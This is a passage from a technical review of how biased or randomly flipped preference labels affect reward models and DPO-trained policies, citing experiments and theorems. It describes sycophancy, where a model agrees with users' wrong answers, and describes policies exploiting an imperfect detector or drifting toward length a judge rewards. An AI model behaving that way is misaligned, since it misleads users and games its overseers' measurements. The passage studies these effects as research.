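The statistic can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.09, so light training reduces agreement.

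Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in practice using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers after being told to agree with the user and 64 after being told to correct the user. Three public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The instructions may also have changed the answers' style, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment.

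They then applied best-of-N selection to ordinary answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. A link between the gap and the change in sycophancy is unsurprising, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the test shows that gaps measured on instructed answers carry over to uninstructed ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise reads the paper as showing that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on bias in the comparisons, not that RLHF always increases it.

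Shapira and colleagues found similar rates in their three reward models, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports large differences among five others. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, it switched to the user's wrong suggestion between 11.7% and 86.9% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

Unwarranted agreement can also grow gradually during training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) trained a model with GRPO, using judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value. Emphasising a value had raised unwarranted agreement by only 0.34 percentage points on average after 10 steps, but after 1,000 steps agreement was higher in every matched comparison. The judges' instructions, rather than flipped labels, caused this increase.

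### Biased preferences and random flips

Shapira and colleagues study bias in the annotators' own choices. An annotator may sincerely favour a supportive answer, or share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the problem of shared mistakes is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they haven't tested this. Flipping labels only towards agreement with the user could produce the same records, and the policy would then drift in the same way.

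Uniform flips at a rate below one half usually only slow the policy's drift, because they don't change which answer gets most of the recorded votes in a pair.

But uniform flips can reverse the drift when some preferences are much stronger than others. In the example where one in ten agreeing answers is very bad, flipping 20% of labels changes the 60% win rate to 56% and the 1% win rate to 20.6%. If half of the starting model's answers agree, and the comparisons pair its answers at random, a Bradley-Terry fit to these records gives agreeing answers an average reward 0.09 higher than corrections, compared with 0.09 lower without flips. Light training then increases agreement slightly, even though the flip rate didn't depend on whether an answer agreed.

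Because the drift depends only on the learned reward, a developer can correct it there whatever its cause. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the trained policy that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. It subtracts from the reward of every agreeing answer a penalty of

(1/t) ln(m₁/m₀),

or nothing if this is negative. If length takes the place of agreement in the two-feature example, the penalty is 0.94, which exactly removes the spurious weight. The remaining weights, (1.26, 0), point in the right direction, and a smaller β can make up for their length.

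The developer still has to know which behaviour is unwanted and detect it reliably. Agreement can be hard to detect because stance is often implicit, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect agreement detector may learn to exploit its errors. They didn't test their minimal correction, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

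## How much do flipped labels harm neural reward models in experiments?

The measured harm depends on the metric. A neural reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred of two answers usually falls slowly as experimenters flip more labels at random. The harm appears at much lower flip rates when they train a policy on flipped labels and compare its answers with another policy's.

### Accuracy falls slowly

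Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public preference datasets after randomly flipping a growing share of the labels. They started from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on evaluation pairs when 30% of the training labels were flipped, as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

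| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS (Chatbot Arena votes) | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues say performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, and they report the same pattern on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Their table supports a weaker claim, because guessing is right half the time. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of that accuracy even if it only guessed. It would lose about a sixth of its advantage over guessing if it kept 95.4% of its peak accuracy, and about three quarters if it kept 78.9%.

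The predicted probabilities changed more visibly than the accuracy, drifting towards one half as the flip rate rose, as expected from the shrinking reward gaps. The drift was fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more wrong labels before any were flipped. But they also found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are often very similar, and small true reward gaps would put the probabilities closer to one half even if every label were correct.

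Flips can even reduce a model's calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced it from 0.183 to 0.086. This can happen when flips offset a model's overconfidence. Suppose a model predicts 95% for pairs that it ranks correctly 75% of the time. If flipping 30% of the labels lowers the prediction to 68% without changing the ranking, the error falls from 20 points to 7, even though the flips add no information.

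These results are for reversed labels, but some studies of label noise replace labels at random instead. With two possible labels, a random replacement is right half the time, so replacing 60% of labels flips only 30%. The difference is larger with graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", to which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fit reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. On a scale with four strengths in each direction and a tie, a random label favours the wrong answer only four times in nine.

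The harm from a flipped label on such a scale can depend on how strong a preference the label records. One of the losses that Afsharrad and colleagues propose adds a logistic penalty for each of the eight thresholds between levels. When the model's reward gap strongly contradicts the label, the gradient of this loss with respect to the gap has a size of up to 8 for a flipped "significantly better" and up to 5 for a flipped "negligibly better". Their other loss, which is based on a likelihood, limits both to 1.

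### Policies get worse sooner

Luo and colleagues tested RW-DPO on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels and ran each setting with three random seeds. They took the training recipe from PLC-DPO, a 2026 method by Cho and colleagues. PLC-DPO uses each pair's margin to estimate the probability that its label is correct, flipped or a tie, then mixes the losses for the three cases.

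After two passes through the data, each policy answered 2,000 prompts. A single automated judge, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared these answers with answers from policies trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A 50% win rate means a method did as well as DPO with unflipped labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
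| Conservative DPO (label smoothing) | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

DPO's 15.5-point fall is far larger than the variation between seeds, but the differences between PLC-DPO and RW-DPO are not. At 30% flips, RW-DPO's standard deviation across seeds was 2.9 points, so its apparent improvement with more flips is probably chance. Conservative DPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate. Their ranking fits the theory, since conservative DPO's smoothing further shrinks the reward gaps that flips have already shrunk, while rDPO is designed to restore them.

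### Why accuracy can hold while win rates fall

Luo and colleagues also measured how often each policy's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs the same way as their unflipped labels. For DPO, this accuracy was 66.7% without flips and 65.3% with 30% flips. The same flips lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and win rate by 15.5 points. Both figures come from the same runs, so differences between datasets or models can't explain the contrast.

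Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and uniform flips at a rate below one half leave the majority of recorded votes on the same side. A model can therefore learn the right order despite frequent flips by combining many pairs that test the same distinction. If annotators always agree and 30% of labels flip, one recorded label is right 70% of the time, the majority of five is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time.

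A policy also responds to the size of the reward gaps, which flips shrink. Experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues give some support to this explanation, because their reward models only picked the best of 20 answers, and that choice doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. On HH-RLHF, adding 20% flips lowered the plain reward model's win rate by 1.7 points and DPO's by 5.0 points. On TL;DR, the drops were 3.0 and 7.6 points.

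The harm may also come from memorisation, because with enough passes through the data, a flexible model can learn individual wrong labels instead of averaging over similar pairs. But in the runs by Luo and colleagues, much of the harm came in the first pass, before any label was repeated. After that pass, DPO's win rate against the same two-pass reference was 37.8% without flips and 26.4% with 30% of labels flipped. Its accuracy was slightly higher with the flips, at 65.9% compared with 64.7%.

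During the second pass, accuracy rose by 2.0 points with clean labels and fell by 0.6 points with 30% flips, a small effect consistent with memorisation. Memorisation could also explain the larger losses of Llama2-7B in the 2024 experiments, but the chat version has the same number of parameters and lost much less on HH-RLHF. The chat version's developers had already trained it on part of that dataset, so it may have learned some of the preferences from unflipped labels.

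Shrinkage doesn't explain everything either. After one pass, rDPO did no better than DPO. Their win rates, averaged over the three flip rates, were 30.4% and 30.0%, and conservative DPO's was 29.3%. When reward gaps are near zero, the gradients of these three losses differ only by a constant factor. An optimiser that normalises gradient size, such as Adam, would largely cancel that factor. Flips would still weaken the signal in each batch relative to its random variation, and rescaling the loss can't fix that. This would also explain why the methods' results differ in the second pass, when the reward gaps are larger, but no one has tested this explanation.

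### The best methods corrected few of the flips

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO kept their win rates above 50% without finding most of the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's corrections from its final model and found that it placed 10–12% of the weight on reversed labels, spread evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, for example, 20% of the correction fell on flipped pairs, the same share as if the pairs had been chosen at random.

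RW-DPO was more selective, reducing the weight of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the others. But at 30% flips, the average flipped pair lost only about 8% of its weight, and almost half of the total correction fell on pairs whose labels had not been flipped. Averaged over all labels, the benefit of correcting flipped pairs and the harm of correcting the others nearly cancel.

Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. The gap was largest after one pass, when PLC-DPO won 48.5% of comparisons, RW-DPO 48.8% and DPO 37.8%. The two methods may have corrected errors already in UltraFeedback, or they may have moved the policy further from its starting point in the same number of steps. DPO with clean labels gained 12 points in its second pass, so it may not have finished improving when it was used as the baseline.

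Resistance to flips also depended on how long the models trained. After one pass over the data, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the win rate by 17 points for RW-DPO and 16 for PLC-DPO, compared with 11 for DPO. Luo and colleagues explain that the weights come from the policy's own margins, which become more informative in the second pass. RW-DPO's flags did become more accurate in that pass, but PLC-DPO also recovered, even though its corrections were no better than random.

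These gains are harder to interpret because the judge is itself a learned reward model. With flips, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO ranked the held-out pairs less accurately than DPO, at 62.4% and 63.0% on average compared with 65.2%, yet the judge rated their answers higher. Their answers may be better in ways that pairwise accuracy misses, or the policies may have moved towards something the judge happens to reward, such as length or a certain style. Human comparisons, or several judges trained on different data, could help separate these explanations.

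### A theorem in which flips barely matter

Im and Li (2025) prove in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that a simplified neural model can have nearly perfect accuracy on new pairs at flip rates close to one half, when preferences are clear and data is plentiful. The result covers training with DPO and several related losses.

In this setting, every prompt has the same two possible answers. The network turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector of length 1 with d entries. The embeddings cluster around one direction for prompts where the first answer is better, and around another where the second is better. Each cluster follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere, and a parameter g measures how tightly the embeddings are concentrated. Before any flips, every label is correct, so no one sincerely votes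 for the worse answer.

Training changes only the network's last layer and stops early. The argument has three steps:

1. At the start, every reward gap is zero, so every pair pulls on the weights with the same force. The weights move along the average of label times embedding, which plays the part of the label-feature covariance c.
2. Uniform flips multiply the expected value of this average by 1 − 2ε. Its direction stays close to the right one as long as the remaining signal is large compared with the random scatter, which is of order √(ln N / N) for N prompts.
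3. Early stopping prevents the boundary between the two predicted answers from turning far from this initial direction.

The theorem therefore allows any flip rate up to

ε ≤ ½ − C × (2 + g)/g × √(ln N / N),

where C depends on the separation of the clusters and on how far the boundary may turn. Within this range, with high probability, the share of new prompts that the model gets wrong is at most a constant times

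exp(−dg² / (5(2 + g))).

The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound, so the guaranteed error stays the same until the flip rate reaches its limit. With d = 512 and g = 1, the exponent is −34 and the error is practically zero. Reducing g to 1/8 raises the exponent to −0.75, which makes the bound weak.

Im and Li also show that the average error must be 50% when half the labels are flipped. Reversing every label reverses every prediction, so the average error at a flip rate of 1 − ε is one minus the average error at ε. This symmetry also means that the curve of error against flip rate has no curvature at one half. Accuracy can therefore stay flat over a wide range of flip rates and then fall almost in a straight line.

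The full conditions are much stricter than this description suggests. The two cluster directions must be more than about 157 degrees apart. Another condition, which ties the angle to the number of prompts, then requires more than e²⁴ (about 26 billion) prompts. That requirement probably comes from the method of proof, because exactly opposite clusters should be the easiest to tell apart.

Im and Li's experiments fall far outside these conditions, so they test only the predicted trend. In simulations with 512-entry embeddings and 200 to 2,000 examples, tighter clusters and more examples kept accuracy high at higher flip rates. Im and Li then trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's datasets about model behaviour. Accuracy held up better on the dataset about acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate) than on the one about removing safety precautions.

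The average embeddings of the two kinds of prompt were 18.3 units apart in the first dataset and 5.1 in the second. The embeddings had an average length of about 140, so these distances correspond to angles of about 8 and 2 degrees. The result supports the idea that separation between the embeddings protects accuracy, but the theorem gives no guarantee at angles this small.

The separation also depends on the model. On both datasets, an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had the largest separation and resisted flips best, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest separation and did worst. Im and Li recommend measuring separation before training, but a developer would have to repeat the measurement for each model.

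### Deep networks and ambiguous preferences

A deep network that can approximate any smooth reward has a different guarantee, which depends on how often preferences are close. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound the reward lost by always choosing the answer with the highest learned reward. They assume that the best answer's win probability against any other is within t of one half for at most a fraction C·t^(h/(1−h)) of prompts, where C is a constant and h is between 0 and 1. A higher h means fewer close preferences.

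Under this assumption, the lost reward is at most a constant times the learned reward's squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2h). Without the assumption, the power is 1/3. If the squared error is 0.001 and h is ½, the assumption lowers the bound from 0.10 to 0.03, ignoring constants. Clear preferences help because an error in the reward changes the choice only when another answer's reward is close to the best one's.

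Reducing the theorem's error bound still takes an enormous amount of data. Suppose the reward depends on ten inputs and has a smoothness of 2, which roughly means it has two well-behaved derivatives. Halving the bound then takes about two million times as many comparisons without the clarity assumption, and about 16,000 times as many when h is ½. Real reward models may learn much faster than these worst-case bounds imply.

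Flipped labels differ from ambiguous preferences, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover uniform flips. The theorem requires the probability that the worse answer wins to approach zero as the reward gap grows, but uniform flips keep that probability at ε or above. A developer can't fix this by choosing a lower h. Uniform flips also don't lower h in the recorded preferences, because they multiply each win probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, which changes the constant in the clarity assumption but not the power of t.

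### What uniform flips leave untested

A neural model can't predict a uniform flip from the content of the answers, so it can fit the wrong label only by memorising that pair. Content-dependent flips follow a pattern that the model can learn and apply to new answers. More data and early stopping help reduce memorisation, but more examples of a consistent pattern make that pattern easier to learn.

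Ordinary accuracy tests may also miss the error that flipped labels cause. In the two-feature example, the reward model learned from content-dependent flips misranked a pair only when one answer was slightly worse and much longer than the other. A benchmark with few such pairs would show little loss of accuracy.

The labels that experimenters treat as clean can contain the same kind of error. If UltraFeedback's original labels favour length too much, a model trained on them learns that preference in full, which raises its accuracy on held-out labels with the same fault. Adding uniform flips then weakens the unwanted preference along with the wanted ones. The comparison measures only the harm from the added flips, not the harm already in the baseline.

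Im and Li suggest that their theorem would also hold if the flip rate varied between examples, with the average rate in place of ε. That requires the rates to be unrelated to the embeddings, because the proof relies on flips being independent of an embedding's position. Suppose the two clusters are equally common and 60 degrees apart, and that 40% of labels flip in the first while none flip in the second. The average rate is 20% and no pair has a rate above one half, but early-stopped training follows a direction that gives the wrong answer for typical prompts in the first cluster. Uniform flips at 20% would leave both clusters on the correct side.

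Luo and colleagues used only uniform flips in their language model runs. They tested content-dependent flips in linear simulations, where no method improved on plain logistic regression's average error of 58 degrees at a flip rate of 40% with skewed features. RW-DPO's steady win rates under uniform flips therefore don't show that it would protect a language model from flips that favour length.

A direct test would train one neural reward model on labels flipped mainly when the preferred answer is shorter, and another on labels flipped uniformly at the same overall rate. The test pairs would need to include much longer answers that are slightly worse, labeled by people who had time to check them. Training a policy on each reward model would then show whether the flips only slowed learning or made answers longer without making them better.
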